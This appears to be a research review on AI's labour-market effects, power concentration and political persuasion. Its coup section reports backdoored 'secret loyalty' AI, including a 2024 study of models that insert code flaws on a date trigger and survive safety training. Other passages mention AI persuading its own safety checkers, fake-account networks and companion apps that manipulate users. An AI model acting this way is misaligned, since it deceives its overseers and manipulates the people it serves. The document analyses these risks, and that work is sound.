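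Companies have adopted AI much more slowly than its test scores have risen. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Fortune (2026) reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, up from less than a fifth at the start of the year. The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Gallup (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before.

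Employment effects should therefore be small so far, whether or not AI eventually replaces many workers. Low adoption also makes it harder to believe that AI explains most of the 1.5 million missing jobs. But the Census figure counts a corner shop and a bank equally, so the businesses that use AI may employ a much larger share of office workers than their share of all businesses.

### Has Amodei's warning come true?

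In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later, nothing close to that has happened, though his time range runs to 2030.

The ADP gap for young workers is the nearest measure of the first part of his prediction. The gap is 19%, which is well short of half even if AI caused all of it. It widened by 4 percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030. To reach 50% by then, it would have to widen almost twice as fast, which is possible given how quickly AI is improving.

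Unemployment is much further from his range. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so 10% unemployment would mean 17 million people looking for work. If AI were responsible for all 1.5 million missing office jobs, and everyone who would have held one were unemployed, that would add less than one percentage point to the unemployment rate.

Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios for 2030 with Anthropic, and only the extreme one reaches Amodei's range. The headline of Jassem (2026), *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, comes from that scenario.

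### Which figures would show a clear effect?

It is well established that large American firms have a shortfall of young workers in jobs exposed to AI, and that there were no widespread job losses through mid-2026. AI plausibly caused much of the shortfall, but this is unproven. The shortfall has grown since interest rates peaked and is concentrated in jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI, and both facts support that explanation. The Danish comparison of workplaces counts against it.

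Repeating the Danish study with data from 2026 would do the most to settle the question. If firms that use agents heavily now hire fewer beginners than similar firms that don't, and the difference appeared only after they adopted agents, the business cycle could not easily explain it. A recovery in general hiring would also help, because young people in exposed jobs should benefit at least as much as others if a hiring slump is the cause, but should remain behind if the cause is AI.

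If AI were replacing experienced workers, it should show up in departures and total employment in the occupations exposed to AI. Departures have been falling since 2022, and employment has held up. If departures rose in these occupations but not in others, while the same firms' output kept growing, that would mean AI was replacing people who already have jobs, not just making first jobs harder to get.

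## Could weaker AI concentrate power in a few hands?

Weaker AI already helps governments watch people, and a handful of companies own most of the chips that run it. Using AI to seize a country, or to govern one without depending on its citizens, would be much harder, because it would require AI that could replace most of the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers need today.

In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the secret police, tried to take over the government. The KGB's special forces refused to storm the Moscow parliament building where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. Officials can also resist by delaying, workers by striking and taxpayers by hiding their income. Big projects need many willing people too. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon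 needs 1.5 million (Hadshar, 2025, *Extreme power concentration*). AI could weaken this check on power in four ways, which require very different abilities.

| Route | What the AI has to do | Is today's AI good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Dominating markets | Work well enough that many businesses depend on it | Yes |
| Repression | Recognise faces and sort through messages | Yes |
| Seizing power | Replace soldiers and officials who might refuse, or hack a whole army | Mostly not |
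| Slow erosion | Do most of the work that pays taxes and runs the state | No |

### A few companies own most of the chips

Developing a model costs the same however many people use it, which favours large companies. A company that spends $10 billion a year on development and has 100 million paying customers has to recover $100 a year from each. A rival with 10 million customers would have to recover $1,000 from each to develop an equally good model.

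The largest projects are also getting more expensive. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, the cost of the biggest training runs rises about 3.3-fold a year. The largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of, built by Amazon for Anthropic, cost about $35 billion. Better methods can save a newcomer some of this money. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than a fifth of the computing used in the largest known run. But a newcomer would still need chips to run experiments and serve customers.

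Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, largely because it designs its own chips. These figures are approximate because they compare chips by their top speed and miss some owners.

Companies that own AI chips often rent them to others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Developers may come to own more of their chips. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, reports that they are becoming large data-centre investors themselves.

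Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. Five owners with equal shares totalling 71% would score about 1,000, and unequal shares would score higher. Under American guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. So there may still be real competition among the owners of AI chips, but there is much less among their suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

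Falling prices are the best reason to doubt that AI companies will be able to charge whatever they like. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, work that cost $1,000 would cost about $12 two years later. Amodei estimates that Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open-weight models, are no more than six to twelve months behind, which also suggests that a company can't overcharge for an old model for long. But customers who need the best model have less choice.

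AI companies are also still small compared with the world economy. Hadshar notes that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at $105 billion a year in August 2026, which is about 0.1%. AI companies could still have a lot of political influence, because a company can shape the rules for its own industry without being a large part of the economy.

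### Watching everyone at once

When East Germany collapsed in 1989, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants to watch a population of 16 million. AI makes this kind of work much cheaper. Suppose 100 million people each write 2,000 words of messages a day. If one person can read 100,000 words in a working day, reading them all would take 2 million people. An AI that cost 10 cents per million tokens could do it for about $10 million a year.

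In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether surveillance AI reduces protest. They used a database of news coverage that recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies. Local police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest.

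Comparing protests in places with more and less AI would therefore be misleading, because troubled places buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, since thunder or heavy rain can keep people at home and local police can't control it. They used an algorithm to find which weather conditions went with unrest, mainly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether these conditions led to less unrest in places whose security agencies had already bought more AI.

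The effect of favourable weather was about a quarter smaller where the stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, and more than half smaller where agencies had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect, which suggests that richer or better-run local governments don't fully explain the result.

The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and in two of the four versions it was significant only at the 10% level. It also concerns protest in favourable weather. In average weather, places with more AI had almost as much unrest as other places, but agencies tend to buy AI after unrest, which distorts that comparison. Agencies that bought AI may also have become tougher in other ways. The result hardly changed when the researchers allowed for police hiring, but they could not measure everything the police did.

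The same study found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Companies that won their first security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Competition between AI companies could therefore spread tools for repression. But Beraja and colleagues say they do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

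Surveillance also produces false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the 100 million people in the earlier example are organising protests, and the AI wrongly flags one innocent person in 100. The police would get a list of about a million names, and at most one in a thousand would be an organiser. A careful government would find that list nearly useless, but a brutal one might not mind the errors, because people who fear being on it will keep quiet.

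A government that can identify its opponents also needs people to arrest them. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's opposition, but when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces let them pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

### Can the law or a supplier say no?

Courts and legislatures can restrict surveillance even when it is cheap. The European Union's AI Act bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes. But existing laws were often written on the assumption that watching people takes a lot of work. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. One record reveals little, but AI could combine thousands of them into a detailed account of someone's life, and do the same for everyone in the country.

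This was one of the issues in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. He said the law had not caught up with what AI could do with purchased data, and that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court. Within days, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said its contract kept similar limits.

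The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse a government, at least in a country with independent courts, but also how weak that protection could be. Competition keeps prices down, but it also makes refusal less effective, because a government can punish a company that refuses and buy from a competitor. Anyone running an open-weight model doesn't need its developer's permission.

### Replacing people who might refuse

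A coup needs accomplices. Suppose a plot depends on 50 officers, any one of whom could expose it, and each is 98% likely to cooperate. The chance that all of them do is 36%. If AI that always obeyed replaced 45 of them, the chance that the other five all cooperate would be 90%.

Officers watch one another during a coup and tend to join the side they expect to win, so a small group can take over a country by persuading everyone else that it has already succeeded. Hadshar points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough. A small automated force could be more convincing than a human one if nobody expected it to hesitate.

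Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three ways AI could make a coup easier in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought.

The simplest way is for a government to replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys its leader instead of the law. A president could then give the AI an order that human officers would have refused. Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on the principle that people must always take part in military decisions. That principle would not rule this out, because the president giving the order is a person.

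The AI could also have a secret loyalty. Someone at the company that trained it might make it serve them while it appeared to work normally for everyone else. If the government and the army then used it widely, that person could have agents in both. The AI might also pass the loyalty on to later models it helped train.

Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Hadshar describes how someone with a large enough advantage in hacking could disable an army's AI systems or turn them against the government.

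Secret loyalties are the closest of these to what AI developers can already do. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. But a model that reacts to a date is much simpler than one that can recognise a good moment for a coup and help carry it out without anyone noticing.

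Exclusive access is limited for now, since Anthropic's internal models are only about two months ahead of its public ones. A long pause in releases protects people from criminals but could give insiders more power. Letting outside evaluators use the internal models reduces this danger, because insiders are then not the only people who know what the models can do.

The strongest objection to all three scenarios is that soldiers still do most of the fighting. Even with perfectly loyal software, a plotter would need enough drones or robots to hold a capital city, and people to fuel, arm and repair them. Coups in mature democracies are also extremely rare, partly because plotters expect people to refuse to help. AI could change that, which makes the record less reassuring.

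Most powerful people would lose out if a rival seized power, so they have a reason to support safeguards. An army could train its AI to refuse illegal orders, require officials from separate institutions to approve its use of force, and have independent experts check it for secret loyalties. It could also buy AI from several developers, so that no single developer controlled all of it. But Hadshar warns that people in authority might remove the safeguards when they became inconvenient. The safeguards would work best if several institutions had to agree before a leader could remove them.

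### When institutions stop depending on people

People could also lose power without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that people influence governments and companies by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot function without them and so have to treat them reasonably well. Every society so far has depended on its people in this way, so it is easy to overlook how much that matters. If AI did nearly all the work, this dependence would disappear.

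Governments depend on their citizens to pay taxes, provide security and run the legal system. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate people or help them be productive. With automated police, it would not have to worry about what officers and their families thought. And if AI wrote and interpreted the laws, they might become too complicated for people to challenge without AI.

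This can happen without an AI that seeks power or a person plotting to seize it, because each step can look sensible to the people taking it. A company that insists on having people make its decisions may lose customers to a faster competitor, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear falling behind.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are well off, perhaps because the state pays them an income, but they have little say in what happens. In the harsher one, people struggle to afford necessities in a very rich economy because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

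Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution can be relied on to correct another. If companies stop paying wages, for example, the state could tax them and give people the money, but people would then become dependent on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. Companies could also use their wealth to change laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. According to the paper, no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

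### Oil states as a warning, with exceptions

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Countries with a lot of oil or minerals often do less for ordinary people than their wealth would allow, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine think governments and companies look after people both because doing so makes them money and because people can threaten their power. A government funded by oil loses the financial reason, and one funded by AI would lose it too.

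They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies began to provide that much in other countries, the curse might be taking hold.

Drago and Laine's own examples show that resource wealth doesn't determine whether ordinary people benefit. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, slightly over $8,000 a year, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers share their wealth when they feel threatened. Oman's sultan, for example, was fighting a rebellion in the early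 1970s.

This explanation makes surveillance more worrying, because if rulers share wealth out of fear of revolt, AI that prevents revolt would remove that reason as well. Norway is a more hopeful example. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its people have shared in the benefits. Countries that strengthen their democratic institutions before AI does most of the work may therefore do much better than those that wait.

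Pensioners are also evidence against the strongest version of the argument. They do little paid work and can't fight in a war, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners have working relatives and live under governments that still need workers. But it suggests that votes can protect people whose labour the economy doesn't need, as long as elections stay fair.

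AI would have to take over far more work than it does now before most governments could ignore their citizens. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. If a government taxed labour income at 35% and capital income at 20%, and had no other taxes, the share of its revenue from workers would fall from 72% to 59%. It would have somewhat less reason to care about them, but it would still depend on them for most of its revenue.

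### If AI stopped improving

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, says they assume that AI progress will continue without interruption. A stall at today's level would make these scenarios much less plausible, because people would still do most of the work and armies would still need soldiers.

If the best AI models stopped improving, open-weight developers could catch up, and customers would have little reason to pay extra for a famous name. But a stall might also frighten investors. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those that hit the railways could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the American railway crash of 1893, bankers such as J. P. Morgan merged many bankrupt lines into a few large systems. So AI models could become available to almost everyone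 while fewer companies owned the chips that run them.

Surveillance would keep spreading, because today's AI is good enough for it and would keep getting cheaper. People who watch governments would benefit too. Beraja and colleagues used a neural network to sort the software that China's surveillance companies produced, and found government purchases in a public database run by the Chinese finance ministry. Journalists with modern AI could do similar work in days. But a government can avoid this scrutiny by keeping its contracts secret, and it is much harder for citizens to hide from cameras.

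If AI stalled at human level instead, the danger of a coup would depend on who attempted it. A company would struggle to get far enough ahead of its rivals, because they would have time to catch up. A head of state wouldn't need such a lead if they had AI that obeyed only them and was as good as human officers, along with machines to do the physical work.

People could also keep slowly losing influence for decades after AI reached human level, as more institutions adopted it. How much they lost would depend heavily on how capable robots became. If AI could do any office job but robots remained clumsy, accountants and civil servants would lose much of their bargaining power, while electricians could still shut down a data centre by going on strike.

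## Can AI manipulate people by tailoring messages to each of them?

Votes can protect people even in an economy that no longer needs their work, but only if voters make up their own minds. AI can change people's minds, though tailoring its messages to each person adds very little. AI persuades most in long conversations full of factual claims. Few people have such conversations about politics in ordinary life, and most of the persuasive effect fades within months.

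### Persuasion or manipulation?

Persuading people means giving them reasons and letting them judge whether the reasons are good. Manipulation bypasses that judgement, for example by lying, concealing an aim or playing on a fear. Tailoring a message can serve either purpose. A doctor might explain a treatment in terms of a patient's own worries, while a fraudster might exploit the fact that the patient lives alone.

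Most experiments measure only how far opinions moved, which doesn't show whether people were persuaded or manipulated. A few also count false claims or hide the AI's aim from participants, which comes closer to testing for manipulation.

AI might influence people by tailoring messages to each of them, answering their objections in conversation, producing messages in enormous volume, or being something they already trust. People who warn about AI manipulation often don't distinguish between these methods, although the evidence for each is very different.

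### What personal data adds

Microtargeting means choosing or writing a message for one person based on data about them. It became famous through Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used data on Facebook users to target political ads in the 2016 American presidential election. The firm probably exaggerated its success.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether GPT-4's messages were more persuasive when tailored to the reader. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, such as age, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote most of them a 200-word argument on one of four political issues. Tailored messages raised support by 4.8 percentage points, while messages that used none of the facts raised it by 6.2 points. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign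 that tailoring helped. Giving GPT-4 nine facts instead of one made no clear difference. The best argument may be the same for nearly everyone, or GPT-4 may have written for a stereotype of the reader's group.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people gave slightly higher ratings to political ads that suited their personality. In each of four studies, 440 to 804 British participants rated ads and answered questions about how open they were to new experiences. The effect was less than half as large when ChatGPT had rewritten the ads to suit different readers, and with the older GPT-3 it fell just short of statistical significance. Simchon and colleagues calculated that well-matched ads could persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people.

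That number counts people whose rating of an ad would rise past the midpoint of a five-point scale. The studies did not measure whether anyone's political opinion had changed. They also compared ads that suited the reader with ads that didn't, rather than with a good ad written for everybody. Hackenburg and Margetts also had GPT-4 write messages based on false facts about the reader, and these were only half as persuasive as the generic ones. Some of the measured benefit of matched ads may therefore come from mismatched ads being less persuasive than generic ones. The same problem affects *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, by Sandra Matz and colleagues, which found that people were willing to give a little more money to a politician whose message matched their ideology.

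In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. They told some of the opponents the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics so they could tailor their arguments. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a person without it. Human opponents who had the information did no better than those who didn't.

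The paper also mistakenly reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, and this result attracted a lot of attention. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) put the benefit at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%. The experiment was too small to show whether tailoring made a large difference or none.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the best estimate, from a much larger experiment with 76,977 people in Britain. It tested three ways of tailoring, including training models on personal data. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to the effect of a conversation (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. An average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so tailoring made it about 5% more effective. *Testing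 theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

In these experiments, the AI had only a few facts about each person and, at most, the person's own explanation of their opinion. A company with years of someone's private messages would know far more, and nobody has tested how much that would help. Personal data can also help a campaign choose whom to contact, which may matter more than tailoring the wording.

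### Conversation and the number of claims

Conversation adds far more to AI's persuasiveness than tailoring does. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more by talking with people than by showing them a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. The table shows how much other changes added to the effect of a conversation.

| Change | Extra effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
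| Tailoring to the person | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much effective compute in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Helping an open-weight model choose persuasive replies | 2.3 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's view. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictive model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

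A stall in AI progress would do little to stop AI from becoming more persuasive, since people could keep improving the instructions and training of existing models. Larger models may not be much more persuasive anyway, at least in single messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that each increase in size improved persuasiveness much less than the last.

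The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and a larger share of their claims were false. With every setting chosen to maximize persuasion, AI moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. It made about 22 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 6, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. Telling a model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many.

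Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with the best human persuaders they could find, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

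AI won largely because it wrote so much so quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were largely unable to tell which persuaders were making false claims.

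AI can also influence what people do. In another of these experiments, people received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which covers petitions as well as donations, suggests that changes in opinion are a poor guide to changes in behaviour, because the fact-filled conversations that change opinions most did less to make people act.

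### Conversations about real candidates

Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that these conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one point. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs found effects of more than ten points, probably because fewer voters had already made up their minds.

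Lin and colleagues also ran experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Across the countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of the chatbots to stick to the facts. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so real campaigns might get different results.

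*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le, compared newer models directly with campaign ads and concluded that AI could be a powerful alternative.

All these effects fade. About a third of the change in support for Harris or Trump remained after a month, as did 36% to 42% of the effect in the 2025 British experiments. In the 2026 study, AI moved people's opinions by 12.9 points, but only 1.9 points remained after about ten months. By then, the effect of human persuaders had become too small to detect.

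### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Experiments like these pay people to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT, let participants get used to it for four weeks, and then divided 3,160 of the participants into groups. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

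Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a question worded like a ballot proposal, hidden persuasion shifted opinions by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The hidden campaign did badly partly because many participants never heard its argument. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the group to hear it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% still never heard it. People who did hear it changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is weaker than a sustained argument, and participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to make the argument were no more persuaded than the rest.

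People also rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its chatbot push harder might change more minds, but it would also be easier to catch.

### From conversations to votes

Suppose a million people vote in a race between two candidates, and one campaign invites all of them to chat with its AI a month before polling day. Each conversation moves support by 2.5 points, in the middle of the range Lin and colleagues found in the United States. Suppose also, generously, that this produces 2.5 extra votes for every 100 people who have the conversation. The other numbers in the table are invented, except for the share of the effect that lasts a month, which is a third.

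| Assumption added at each step | Votes moved |
|---|---|
| Everyone has the conversation | 25,000 |
| Only 2% of voters agree to have it | 500 |
| A third of the effect lasts until polling day | 167 |
| A rival campaign persuades half as many people the other way | 83 |

If all 83 people switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by about 167 votes. That would hardly ever change the result, but it could. At the same rates, the margin would change by about 1,000 votes in an electorate of six million. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million.

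The share of voters who have the conversation makes by far the biggest difference. If it rose from 2% to 20%, the campaign would move ten times as many votes. Tailoring each conversation would make it about 5% more effective, adding four votes to the 83. Cheaper computing would also add few votes, because the campaign already has enough messages and lacks people willing to listen.

A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience. Suppose half the voters use its chatbot, which quietly argues for one side of a ballot measure for eight weeks. If that moves votes by 1 percentage point, as Velez and colleagues estimated, the company moves 5,000 votes. The estimate includes people who never hear the argument. Opposing campaigners would struggle to answer a message they didn't know about.

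The 5,000 figure is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the real effect on votes could be zero. Velez and colleagues also chose a topic where opinions should be easy to change, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. But the calculation suggests that whoever controls a widely used assistant could have more influence than a campaign that has a more persuasive AI but no audience.

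### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the November 2026 American elections used AI mainly to make ads. Nieman Lab, citing Poynter, reported that they and their supporters had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republicans were responsible for about 90% of the ads. Some uses were harmless, such as replacing stock footage, but one ad showed a Texas Senate candidate giving a speech that never happened. Fortune reported that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose it.

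These ads are closer to ordinary advertising than to the conversations in the experiments. AI made them cheap to produce, but campaigns still had to pay to show them to people. The fake speech is manipulation by any definition, and it did not need to be tailored to anyone. The election results are weak evidence of whether the ads worked. Democrats won both houses of Congress even though Republicans used AI more, but they might have won by more if Republicans had used it less.

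Voters seldom discussed the elections with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in only 0.01%. People who raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

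### Networks of fake accounts

Fake accounts offer another way to reach people who haven't asked for political advice. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that used its models to write posts and comments. None seemed to have gained a much larger audience by using the models. A year later, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts. Claude decided when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral.

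Russia's campaign on Twitter in 2016 shows why a large number of posts may achieve little. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found that 1% of the American users they studied accounted for 70% of the views of posts from the Russian accounts. Most of these users were strong Republicans. The researchers found no measurable link between seeing the posts and changes in opinion or voting.

AI accounts might be more persuasive if they answer people individually. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested this on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. Their AI accounts guessed users' age, politics and other characteristics from old posts, and some invented personal histories, including one that posed as a rape survivor. A draft paper reported that the accounts changed minds several times as often as people did, but the researchers decided not to publish it after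 an outcry in 2025. The method was plainly manipulative, but the audience was also unusually receptive, since these users had invited others to argue with them.

A network of fake accounts can also make a fringe opinion look popular without arguing for it. None of the experiments on conversation measure this effect, so they may underestimate what such networks can do.

### Companions and assistants

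Many young people already use AI for advice and companionship. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, reported by 404 Media in November 2026, found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In the United States, a Common Sense Media survey found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion.

People might believe an AI they have used for years more readily than a stranger's chatbot. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that people will defer to ad-funded AI assistants, whose owners could sell control over the assistants' biases to the highest bidder. It also acknowledges that the effect could be negligible, because advertisers and campaigners have long been refining their methods.

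There is very little direct evidence on whether trusting an AI makes people easier to persuade. In the eight-week experiment, hidden persuasion had nearly three times as much effect on people who already trusted the chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Getting used to an assistant for four weeks is also very different from confiding in a companion every night. The experiment therefore can't show how much a trusted companion could change a lonely teenager's views.

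Companies that run AI companion apps have a commercial reason to manipulate users into talking for longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined what popular companion apps said when users tried to leave. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In experiments, these replies kept people chatting for longer, mostly by making them curious or annoyed. The tactics were crude and needed no psychological profile of the user.

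### Are people too hard to reach?

Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, thinks that superhumanly persuasive AI is nowhere near skewing election results. He worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions. Sceptics have long argued that people pay little attention to politics, already hold firm views and hear from both sides. They also used to argue that AI would add little to what skilled human persuaders could do. The debaters' defeat has badly weakened that last argument as it applies to written conversations, but the eight-week experiment supports their other arguments.

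However, assistants will have more chances to influence people if people ask them for help with more decisions. Some assistants now start conversations and act without being asked, and Meta said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its personal agent, Muse. A company might also train its model to be persuasive, whereas Velez and colleagues only changed the instructions they gave to ordinary models.

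Reaching people is also much less of an obstacle when only a few matter. A lobbyist might need to convince ten officials, and a fraudster only one victim. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with harmful aims could try to persuade the people who check whether it is safe. These people already spend their working days reading what the AI writes.

### Which remedies work?

Telling people that a message comes from AI does not seem to make it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling AI-generated messages did not change how persuasive they were. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, about three-quarters of the people who faced GPT-4 recognised it as AI, and participants who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than those who thought they faced a person. They may have guessed it was AI because it argued well. Labels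 could still help with a different problem, by stopping people from mistaking a fake speech for a real one.

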